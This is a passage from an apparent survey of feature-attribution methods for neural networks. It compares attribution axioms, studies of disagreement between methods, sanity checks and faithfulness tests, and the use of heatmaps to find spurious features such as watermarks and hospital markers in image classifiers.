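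Sarpong and Commey compare 25 local methods on nine axioms. The table below covers these five and differs from theirs where a small example is enough to decide whether a method satisfies an axiom. Its entries apply when the baseline is fixed, SmoothGrad uses enough samples, RISE and LIME use every mask, and LIME has no regularization penalty.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Dummy | Implementation invariance | Symmetry |
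|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient times input | Bias-free ReLU networks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LRP-0 | Bias-free networks | No | ReLU networks | ReLU networks | ReLU networks |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Guided backpropagation | No | No | No | No | No |
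| Occlusion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RISE | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| LIME | No | Yes | Some weightings | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

DeepLIFT is one of the methods for which the entries differ, since Sarpong and Commey credit it with the dummy property. Sundararajan and colleagues used a pair of networks to show that it lacks implementation invariance:

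ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks compute the same function. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. A network that subtracts the second's output from the first's always outputs 0, yet the Rescale rule would give its inputs attributions of −0.5 and 0.5.

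IG and Shapley values satisfy all five axioms but can still disagree, so the axioms do not determine a single method. For f = x₁²x₂ at (1,1), with a zero baseline, IG gives (2/3, 1/3) because the first feature is squared. Shapley values give (1/2, 1/2) because the score is 0 if either feature is missing. IG is the only path method that satisfies its axioms, and Shapley values are the only method that satisfies theirs among ways of dividing v(S), the output with only the features in S present.

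Another axiom, continuity, requires that attributions do not jump when the input changes slightly. Sarpong and Commey say that IG satisfies it, but IG does so only for smooth models. For min(c, w), IG assigns the entire score to the smaller feature. Changing the input from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) therefore changes the attribution from (0, 0.99) to (0.99, 0), although the score stays at 0.99. Shapley values give (0.495, 0.495) at both points.

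### Zeros and halves on the watermark model

The next table collects the results for the watermark model at (1,1). Unless it says otherwise, the baseline is (0,0).

| Result for (c,w) | Method | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Gradient saliency, gradient times input, LRP-0; also Grad-CAM, if the cap comes after its feature maps | A small change to either feature leaves the score at 1 |
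| (0, 0) | Occlusion | Removing one feature leaves the score at 1 |
| (0, 0) | IG and DeepLIFT from the baseline (1,0) | Stamping an unstamped photograph of the animal changes nothing |
| (0, 0) | Deconvolution, guided backpropagation, LRP-αβ | The result depends on how the network is wired |
| About (0.08, 0.08) | SmoothGrad with noise of 0.5 | Noise brings the sum below the cap 8% of the time |
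| (1/4, 1/4) | Expected Gradients and conditional Shapley values, if half the data are (1,1) and half (0,0) | Equal shares of the rise from the average score of 1/2 |
| (1/4, 1/4) | Boundary-based IG | Equal shares of the rise from a decision threshold of 1/2 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | LIME, if each removal halves a mask's weight | The slopes of a fit that favours nearly complete photographs |
| (0.45, 0.45) | Split IG, stopped at 90% of the rise | Equal shares of most of the rise from 0 |
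| (1/2, 1/2) | IG, DeepLIFT, Shapley values, KernelSHAP | Equal shares of the rise from 0 to 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | LIME with equal weights | The average effect of showing each feature |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | Path methods that change one feature first | All credit goes to the first feature |
| One feature | Extremal Perturbations, limited to one feature | Either feature is enough for the full score |
| Both or neither | Meaningful Perturbations | Only removing both lowers the score, and the size penalty decides whether that is worthwhile |
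| Equal weights | Score-CAM | Each feature alone gives the full score |
| (1, 1) | RISE | The average score when the feature is visible |
| (1, 1) | DFAX | Each feature is always present in the predicted class and never outside it |

Most of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Cropping out the watermark confirms occlusion's 0, and adding the two features to an empty picture in both orders confirms the Shapley value of 1/2. The two results are compatible because a feature can share the credit for a rise in the score and still be unnecessary when the other is present.

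Which number matters for robustness depends on how the data is expected to change. If the new archive contains the same animals without watermarks, the 0 is the relevant number, and it correctly implies that nothing will go wrong. If the archive contains landscapes with watermarks, the relevant number is the watermark's effect by itself, f(0,1) − f(0,0) = 1. Neither the 0 nor the 1/2 measures this effect, and the 1 from RISE matches it only by coincidence, since RISE gives even an irrelevant patch of sky 3/4.

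The zeros from guided backpropagation and deconvolution are harder to defend, because both methods also give (0, 0) below the cap, where each feature does affect the score.

### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied disagreement on real data in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. Nearly all thought the raw attribution scores were not comparable across methods, and instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

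The study turns these criteria into six measures, four of which compare the k features that each method ranks highest. Suppose the first method's top three features for a loan decision are income (+), age (−) and debt (+), and the second method's are age (+), income (+) and savings (+).

- Feature agreement is 2/3, because the lists share two of three features.
- Sign agreement is 1/3, because only income is in both lists with the same sign.
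- Rank agreement is 0, because neither shared feature has the same position in both.
- Signed rank agreement, which requires the same position and sign, is also 0.

The other two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare how the methods order a chosen set of features.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, gradient saliency, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and IG. They used the COMPAS records of 4,937 criminal defendants (seven features), 1,000 German credit applications (20 features), news sentences, and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression and tree ensembles to the image network ResNet-18.

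On the news sentences, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. With the neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On photographs, agreement depended on feature size. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments, and 0.001 between IG and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

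Some of these measures are hard to interpret without a chance level. Two random rankings of the seven features in COMPAS share 71% of their top five on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 there would be no better than chance. For a news sentence of about 44 words, random rankings have an average rank agreement of about 0.02, so a value slightly below 0.1 is low but still above chance.

Sarpong and Commey say the study found a median rank correlation below 0.5. The study's results section gives no such overall median, and the study uses 0.5 as the threshold below which a correlation indicates more than trivial disagreement.

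The pattern of disagreement fits the theory. Gradient saliency agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures a feature's effect per unit of change, while the second multiplies that effect by the feature's value or its change from the baseline.

This difference can reverse the ranking of features even in a linear model. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.5 per previous offence and 0.05 per year of age. Both methods are correct, but for a 40-year-old with two previous offences, the gradient ranks offences first (0.5 against 0.05) and gradient times input ranks age first (2 against 1).

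In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies five pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it and gradient times input in only 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third said that one explanation matched their intuition better, a criterion that would usually favour an explanation that leaves out the watermark.

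The paper's most prominent figure, that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements, is based on only 14 participants, those who had met disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules, such as a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two proposed to measure which explanation was more faithful.

### Error or different questions

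Deng and colleagues argue that if there is a single truly faithful attribution, such differences mean some methods must be unfaithful. Sarpong and Commey reject that condition and think the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed. The watermark model supports their view, since its formula is fully known but still does not determine one correct way to divide the score.

Some disagreements do come from error. Two runs of LIME that differ only in their random masks estimate the same quantity, so any difference between their results is error. An IG result computed with too few points is also inaccurate. Krishna and colleagues largely ruled out such errors as the explanation for their results by increasing the number of samples until the attributions settled or by using far more samples than usual. The disagreements they found therefore probably come mostly from differences in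 what the methods measure.

The defence that two methods measure different things is convincing only if someone can state what each one measures and check the result by running the model. Occlusion easily meets this condition, but guided backpropagation doesn't, because its attributions can change when an engineer rewrites the network without changing any output.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement as something developers can control, and trains models so that different methods agree more. Agreement would make explanations easier to present, but it would not show that the model is sound. If the watermark model had no cap, its score would be c + w, and gradients, IG, occlusion and Shapley values would all give (1, 1), but the model would still wrongly detect the animal in every watermarked landscape.

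## Testing whether an attribution reflects the model

Researchers could settle many disagreements between methods by comparing them with a correct attribution, but a trained network has no written rules from which to derive one. Experts can mark the pixels that ought to matter, but Dembinsky and colleagues point out that plausibility to people does not necessarily match faithfulness to the model. Even a known formula, such as the watermark model's f(c,w) = min(1, c+w), may not determine a single correct attribution.

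Some researchers plant a feature in the training data so that they know what the model relies on. For ordinary models, they check for a result they would expect if the attribution were faithful.

| Test | What the tester changes | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Weight randomisation | The network's weights | The map changes |
| Label randomisation | The training labels of a second network | The two networks' maps differ |
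| Deletion | Pixels of an image, highest attribution first | The score falls quickly |
| Insertion | Pixels of a blank or blurred image, in the same order | The score rises quickly |
| ROAR | Pixels of all images, before training a new network | The new network is less accurate |
| ROAD | Pixels of test images, filled in from their surroundings | The original network soon makes errors |
| Input shift | A constant added to every input and cancelled inside the network | The map stays the same |

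### Randomising the weights or the labels

An attribution map that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network cannot help debug the trained one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 steps, working from the output back to the input. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. They also randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact.

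For the second test, they shuffled the training labels so that they were unrelated to the images. The network memorised the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared this network's attribution maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
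| Gradient saliency | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes |
| Gradient times input, IG | Signs change, outlines stay visible | Signs change, outlines stay visible |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit stays highlighted |

Guided Grad-CAM did not respond to random weights either. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues randomised all the weights of a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The guided backpropagation maps from before and after were almost indistinguishable. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model.

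The result for IG depends on whether the maps are compared using signed or absolute attributions. Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but it stayed high for absolute values because both maps are multiplied by the same input image. For a white digit on a black background, for example, both maps are 0 everywhere outside the digit.

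Ignoring the sign of the attributions therefore makes IG look less sensitive to the model than it is. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that IG's rank correlation dropped to nearly zero when only the last layer was randomised, and that DeepLIFT responded to random weights too.

### How the task and the similarity measure affect the verdict

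Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task can decide the outcome of a sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a random network may respond to it, as a trained one does. Correct maps for both networks would then look alike, and the similarity would not indicate a flaw in the attribution method.

They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network. Guided backpropagation thus passed a test it had failed on ordinary images.

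The evidence consists of example maps for two methods, and it does not solve the problem with the X-rays, because a doctor has to use the images available and the map on those images did not show whether the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to distinguish between the methods, not that guided backpropagation is reliable.

The similarity measure causes a different problem. Many studies use SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch, based partly on how their pixel values vary together. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that unrelated noise brings this index close to its minimum. A method that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect score on the randomization check. Gradients of deep ReLU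 networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should often change little when the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, whether its weights are trained or random, so the lake should be blank in the map both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to remain influential through random layers. The paper gives a formula for two equally large groups of units that feed a randomly weighted unit. If one group's activations are at least ten times as large as the other's, and that group adds a positive amount, the weaker group adds more at most about 3% of the time. In residual networks such as ResNet-34, skip connections also carry part of the signal past the randomised weights unchanged.

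These arguments help to explain a conflict between two kinds of test. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches with blurred copies and recorded the network's confidence. Confidence fell much more when guided backpropagation or several variants of LRP ranked the patches than when gradients, gradient times input or IG did. Weight randomisation put the methods in the opposite order. Binder helped to develop LRP, which does poorly under randomisation, but the argument about noise holds regardless. The success of guided backpropagation is a less convincing defence, because a map that traces outlines may find important patches in photographs of single objects without showing why the network chose the class.

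Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes/no test of whether the map responds to the weights at all. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test instead. Their first version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison, which removes much of the advantage of noisy methods. Gradient saliency and SmoothGrad then did worse, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 on the VGG-16 network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

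Their second version makes no pairwise comparison. It randomises the whole network and computes the relative rise in the map's complexity:

rise = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

Complexity here is the entropy of a histogram of the attributions, which is low if most pixels have similar values and high if the values spread evenly over the range. The score is the relative rise in complexity, so an increase from 2 to 2.5 scores 0.25. Noise has about the same entropy before and after, so it scores about 0 and no longer gets the best result. A positive score shows that the map lost structure when the network's weights were randomized, but not that the original structure was correct.

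Later studies have been slow to adopt these corrections. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses rank correlation with absolute values, and treats low similarity as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. Binder and colleagues' noise example shows why that inference is too strong.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion tests change the image and leave the network alone:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution.
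2. Replace the highest-ranked pixel or patch with a neutral value, such as the average colour.
3. Run the network and record the probability of the original class.
4. Repeat for L steps and average the drops.

One common summary is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = [1/(L+1)] · Σₖ [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and the sum runs from 1 to L. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.3, the drops are 0.4 and 0.6, and AOPC is 1/3. Testers then average over many images. Insertion runs the other way, starting from an empty or blurred image and adding the highest-ranked pixels first.

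The two directions can reward different maps. Add a patch of sky, which the watermark model ignores, and compare two rankings at (1,1):

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Scores during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Animal, watermark, sky | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Animal, sky, watermark | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

The first ranking does better on the deletion test because the model's score falls sooner. Both rankings do equally well on the insertion test because the animal alone produces the full score, so a map can leave out the spurious feature without getting a worse insertion result.

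Deleting pixels also produces images unlike the training data, so the network's confidence may fall because the image is damaged rather than because those pixels mattered. The values chosen to replace deleted pixels can favour attribution methods that use the same values. For example, occlusion with grey patches measures almost the same thing as the first step of a deletion test with grey patches.

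In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined how much such details affect the tests. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels each, and deleted up to 100 pixels from each of 10,000 test images. They compared four attribution methods and included an edge detector as a control.

Gradient times input ranked first when pixels were replaced with the average colour, but a version of SHAP ranked first when random colours were used. Another test deleted the lowest-ranked pixels first, which should leave the score high if the map is good. This reversed the ranking, with the edge detector among the best methods and gradient times input last. An edge detector gives low values to large areas of even colour, and replacing these with the average colour removes little that the network needs. Along an edge, the same replacement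 changes the contrast but leaves the edge in place.

Tomsett and colleagues also measured whether the ranking of methods stayed the same from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any version of the tests was 0.48, or 0.37 when the edge detector was excluded.

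A second measure is the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the drop in confidence when only that pixel is removed. It is supposed to measure the same property as AOPC, but the two were at most weakly correlated across images, with coefficients ranging from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for gradient saliency.

Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network and present their results as proof only that the tests can be unreliable. The averages over all 10,000 images were precise, so a deletion test with fixed settings can rank methods overall. But it gives little guidance about which map to trust for an individual image, which is what a doctor or an auditor needs to know.

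### Retraining after removal

Deletion may lower the score partly because the images look damaged. Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), computes a map for every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with a constant colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, so that it is tested on the same kind of damage it was trained on. The larger the loss of accuracy, the more useful information the map located.

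Removing any pixels lowers accuracy somewhat, so random removal serves as the control. On ImageNet, a network retrained after 90% of the pixels were removed at random still classified more than 60% of the photographs correctly, compared with about 77% for a network trained on intact ones. Gradient saliency, guided backpropagation, IG and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than this control. Only two variants of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, clearly beat it. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over those copies.

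These results do not show that the other maps misdescribe the original network, because the retrained network can use different features. Suppose half the training photographs show an animal and a watermark, (1,1), and half show neither, (0,0). If the original classifier uses only the watermark, f = w, the correct attribution gives the watermark 1 and the animal 0. ROAR removes the watermark from every photograph and trains a new classifier, which learns to recognise the animal and is still 100% accurate. Accuracy would also stay at 100% if the map had wrongly highlighted the sky and ROAR had removed that instead.

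If the tester removes two features, the map that highlights both the animal and the watermark scores best, because the new classifier's accuracy then falls to chance, or 50%. But that map is wrong for f = w, which uses only the watermark. ROAR therefore measures where the data contain information about the label, much as conditional Shapley values do, and this can differ most from what the model uses when a spurious feature is redundant. The test also takes a lot of computation, since a new network must be trained for each method and each share of removed pixels, and Tomsett and colleagues left it out of their experiments partly for this reason. Its result applies to the method as a whole rather than to any single map.

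Rong and colleagues identified another information leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). If a map is so accurate that the removed pixels form the silhouette of a bird, the retrained network can recognise the bird from the shape of the removed area, and the map gets a poor score because of its accuracy.

Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills the hole so that its shape is hard to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours, with less weight on the diagonal ones. It solves for all missing pixels together, then adds a little noise. The filled images look less damaged than images with grey holes, so ROAD runs the original network on them without retraining. Rong and colleagues report that ROAD takes up to 99% less computing time than ROAR, and that the results of removing the highest-ranked pixels first agree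 better with those of removing the lowest-ranked pixels first.

For the classifier f = w, ROAD credits the correct attribution. It fills the stamped corner with the surrounding colours and, unlike a generative model, does not restore the watermark, so the score falls from 1 to 0. When large areas are missing, though, the averages produce smooth blobs that do not appear in real photographs, so ROAD only reduces the off-manifold problem.

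### Adding a constant to every input

Two engineers can encode the same photographs differently, one with black as 0 and white as 1, the other with black as −1 and white as 0. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans and colleagues required that such a choice should not affect the attribution. They add a constant m to every input and subtract its effect from the bias of the first layer:

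v·(x + m) + (b − v·m) = v·x + b

Here v is a unit's weights and b is its bias. Every unit has the same activation as before, so the two networks make identical predictions for the same photograph.

Gradient saliency passes because the slopes are the same, but gradient times input fails. For the watermark model at (0.3, 0.3), gradient times input gives (0.3, 0.3). If the second engineer adds 1 to every watermark value, the input becomes (0.3, 1.3) and the model becomes min(1, c+w−1). The score is still 0.6, but the attribution is now (0.3, 1.3).

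Whether IG passes depends on the baseline. With an empty picture as the baseline, IG gives (1/2, 1/2) for the original input (1,1). The shift changes the photograph to (1,2) and the empty picture to (0,1), and IG from that new baseline still gives (1/2, 1/2). If the user keeps the baseline at (0,0), which now represents a watermark value of −1, IG gives (2/3, 4/3). Kindermans and colleagues likewise found that IG passes when the baseline is a black image, which shifts with the data, and fails when it is a fixed vector of zeros.

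The practical lesson is to define the baseline by what it depicts rather than setting it to zero. The shift is a weak test of faithfulness because guided backpropagation also passes it. That method uses only the weights and the units' activations, which the shift does not change.

### Where evaluation stands

In January 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from their 362 papers into 41 groups by how they work and linked them to seven desirable properties: fidelity (which corresponds to faithfulness), continuity (which is close to attribution stability), parsimony, plausibility, coverage, consistency and efficiency. A short, plausible and quickly computed explanation may still misdescribe the model, so a high average over all seven would be weak evidence of faithfulness.

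Recent comparisons disagree on which method is best. Spectral IG, AttnLRP and DFAX each ranked first in a different study, but the studies compared different sets of methods on different models, and two of the three methods were proposed in the same study that ranked them first. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein and colleagues proposed no new attribution method. They applied 20 metrics to 17 methods in 7,560 combinations of settings. Expected Gradients ranked highest overall, but they warn that conflicting metrics make such rankings unreliable.

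Sarpong and Commey report that even evaluations on the same benchmarks give incompatible results about which method is most faithful. They ask researchers to state choices such as the baseline alongside the heatmap.

The critique goes further in Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. They think the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what an explanation is for, and they make four demands of post-hoc methods:

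- a definition of the explanation that fits its purpose, such as debugging or auditing
- precise properties with rigorous tests, which in most cases must include faithfulness
- an evaluation of whether the explanation helps people with a particular task
- a way for users to act on the explanation and feed corrections back to the model

To support this, they had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers introduced new methods, 11% formally defined the goal, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included user studies. These figures are estimates, since the language model agreed with the human check on only 88% of 25 sampled answers. A claim to have tested faithfulness may also rest on any of the tests above.

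They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Feature attribution was the most popular approach, used by 71%, who named 16 techniques. About half chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. Nearly a quarter had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Yet three quarters said the methods had helped at least moderately. The sample is small, but it suggests that many people find attributions useful without being able to tell whether they are right.

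Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, with theory coming later. They reply that deep learning engineers could see prediction errors fall on shared benchmarks, while explanation research has no equally clear sign of progress.

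## Finding spurious features in trained models

Developers can use attributions to search a trained model for spurious features that nobody suspected. Even an imperfect attribution method is useful here, because an experiment afterwards can expose its mistakes. The usual search has four steps:

1. Compute attributions for many inputs, such as all the photographs of one class.
2. Group the inputs whose attributions look alike.
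3. Have a person inspect each group and name the feature its members share.
4. Add that feature to some inputs, remove it from others, and measure how the prediction changes.

Only step 4 tests whether the model relies on the feature. A heatmap is only a reason to run that test, because some methods highlight a watermark for its sharp edges even when the model doesn't use it.

Testers need to both add and remove the feature. The table shows both changes applied to four small models from earlier sections, where c is the animal and w is the watermark.

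| Model | Score when the watermark is removed from (1,1) | Score when the watermark is added to (0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| f = c | Stays at 1 | Stays at 0 |
| f = w | Falls from 1 to 0 | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| f = min(1, c+w) | Stays at 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| f = cw | Falls from 1 to 0 | Stays at 0 |

A tester who removed only the watermark could not distinguish the watermark model, min(1, c+w), from a model that ignores watermarks. The two changes together distinguish all four models.

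### The horse photographs

The best-known example is from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image classifier that summarises local patterns and feeds the summary to a linear model. Both had to recognise 20 kinds of objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The two models were about equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher classifier.

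LRP heatmaps showed the network's relevance on the horse and rider, while for some photographs most of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was on a small source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and these all came from the same online horse-picture collection. Researchers had used the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

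Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". The classifier therefore behaved like f = w on these photographs. The paper calls such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

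### Grouping heatmaps automatically

Inspecting thousands of heatmaps by hand is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to group them. SpRAy computes an LRP map for each photograph of a class, shrinks it to a grid of 20 by 20 cells, and links it to the k most similar maps. For n photographs, they set k to log n. A matrix called the graph Laplacian then describes the links:

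L = D − W

W contains the strength of the link between each pair of maps, and the diagonal of D contains the total strength of each map's links. L has one zero eigenvalue for each group of connected maps that has no links to other maps. For example, if four maps form two separate pairs, each joined by a link of strength 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2.

Real groups are rarely so separate. If a link of strength 0.1 joins one map of the first pair to one of the second, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1. All four maps now form a single connected group, but the jump from 0.095 to 2 shows that it consists of two loosely connected parts. SpRAy uses such jumps to estimate the number of groups, and a person then inspects the groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues rescaled L so that they could compare classes of different sizes.

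For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy separated the horse photographs into four groups. In one, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two groups showed the source tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. The neural network's heatmaps formed essentially a single group. Clustering the photographs instead of the heatmaps sorted them by scene and colour and did not isolate the tag.

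SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needs square images, so their software padded non-square photographs by copying their border pixels. In photographs of flying aeroplanes, this often produced smooth blue strips. In one group of aeroplane heatmaps, the relevance fell on these strips.

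Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by filling the space in other ways. In aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average score for "aeroplane", random noise the most and plain sky blue the least. In photographs without aeroplanes, adding strips of a suitable plain colour raised the score. The network therefore used the strips, although they did not think it relied mainly on them to recognise aeroplanes.

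Both classifiers found horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles, but accuracy alone cannot show whether they used the hurdles. The network's heatmaps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider's knees rather than the hurdles. The network may have recognised these horses easily because a horse photographed from the front in mid-jump has a tall, narrow outline. Someone would have to edit the hurdles out of the photographs to confirm this explanation.

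*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts SpRAy to larger datasets. It projects an intermediate result of the clustering onto a two-dimensional plot, where a person can look for groups.

SpRAy shares the weaknesses of the attribution method it uses. With the basic LRP rule, the watermark model's maps of stamped animals would all be blank, so grouping them would reveal nothing.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy to label which training images contain a spurious feature. Many correction methods need such labels, and Delzer and Bender knew of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling by hand. SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or when very few images broke the usual pattern.

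The number of links helps explain the problem with rare images. In a class of 1,000 photographs, log n is about 7 if the logarithm is natural, so each map has about seven links. Suppose only five of the photographs show the animal without a watermark. Each of their maps has only four others like it, so at least three of its seven links go to maps of watermarked photographs. The five maps cannot form a separate group, however much they differ from the rest.

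### Hospitals as a spurious feature

In medical images, the spurious feature can be a sign of where the image was taken. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested how well pneumonia detectors work outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, including 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health. In their review of such failures, Delzer and Bender describe a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in X-rays instead of signs of disease in the lungs. The markers helped predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

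A pneumonia detector could score well above chance by recognising only which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose that 30% of X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia and 2% of those from another, and that each hospital supplies half of the data. A model that gives every X-ray from the first hospital the same higher score would rank a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it about 76% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital, the figure would be 50%, no better than guessing.

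Held-out X-rays from the same two hospitals would not reveal the problem, because they have the same difference in pneumonia rates. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee raised a similar concern about COVID-19 detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021).

Testing a detector at a new hospital can reveal that it is unreliable, but not why, because the hospital may have different patients and equipment, or doctors who label X-rays differently. If heatmaps highlight a printed marker, testers can measure its effect separately by erasing it from some X-rays and adding it to others.

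### Salient ImageNet

Heatmaps of source tags and printed markers are easy to group because these features stay in much the same place, but water around a duck or a hand holding a beetle can appear anywhere in a photograph. *Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) therefore groups images by the neurons they activate instead of by the shape of their heatmaps.

They started with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by adversarial training, which tends to give neurons that people can interpret more easily. Its last layer before the class scores has 2,048 neurons, too many to inspect for every class. Singla and Feizi ranked the neurons for each class by

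importance = average activation × weight into the class score

where the average is over the training images that the network assigns to the class. For example, a neuron with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 has an importance of 0.6. The last layer is linear, so the importances of all its neurons add up to the average class score, apart from a constant. They are attributions to neurons instead of pixels.

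For each class, Singla and Feizi kept the five most important neurons. Five workers on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk judged each neuron, using the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of the relevant areas, and copies of the images altered to activate it more strongly. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires. They counted a neuron as a core feature if most workers said it responded to the main object, and as a spurious one if most chose the background or a separate object.

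They then took the 65 images in the class that most strongly activated the neuron and used the neuron's heatmaps as masks for the feature. This extended each judgement from five images to 65 without further labelling. To check this, they asked workers to compare the images with the strongest and weakest activations among the 65. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers agreed that both showed the same thing.

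Singla and Feizi chose 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including those on which several models did best and worst. They examined five neurons per class, 1,160 in total, of which 160 were spurious and 1,000 were core. At least one neuron was spurious in 93 classes, and all five were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". The resulting dataset, Salient ImageNet, contains 52,521 images.

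They used the masks to test ordinary networks by adding noise to one region at a time:

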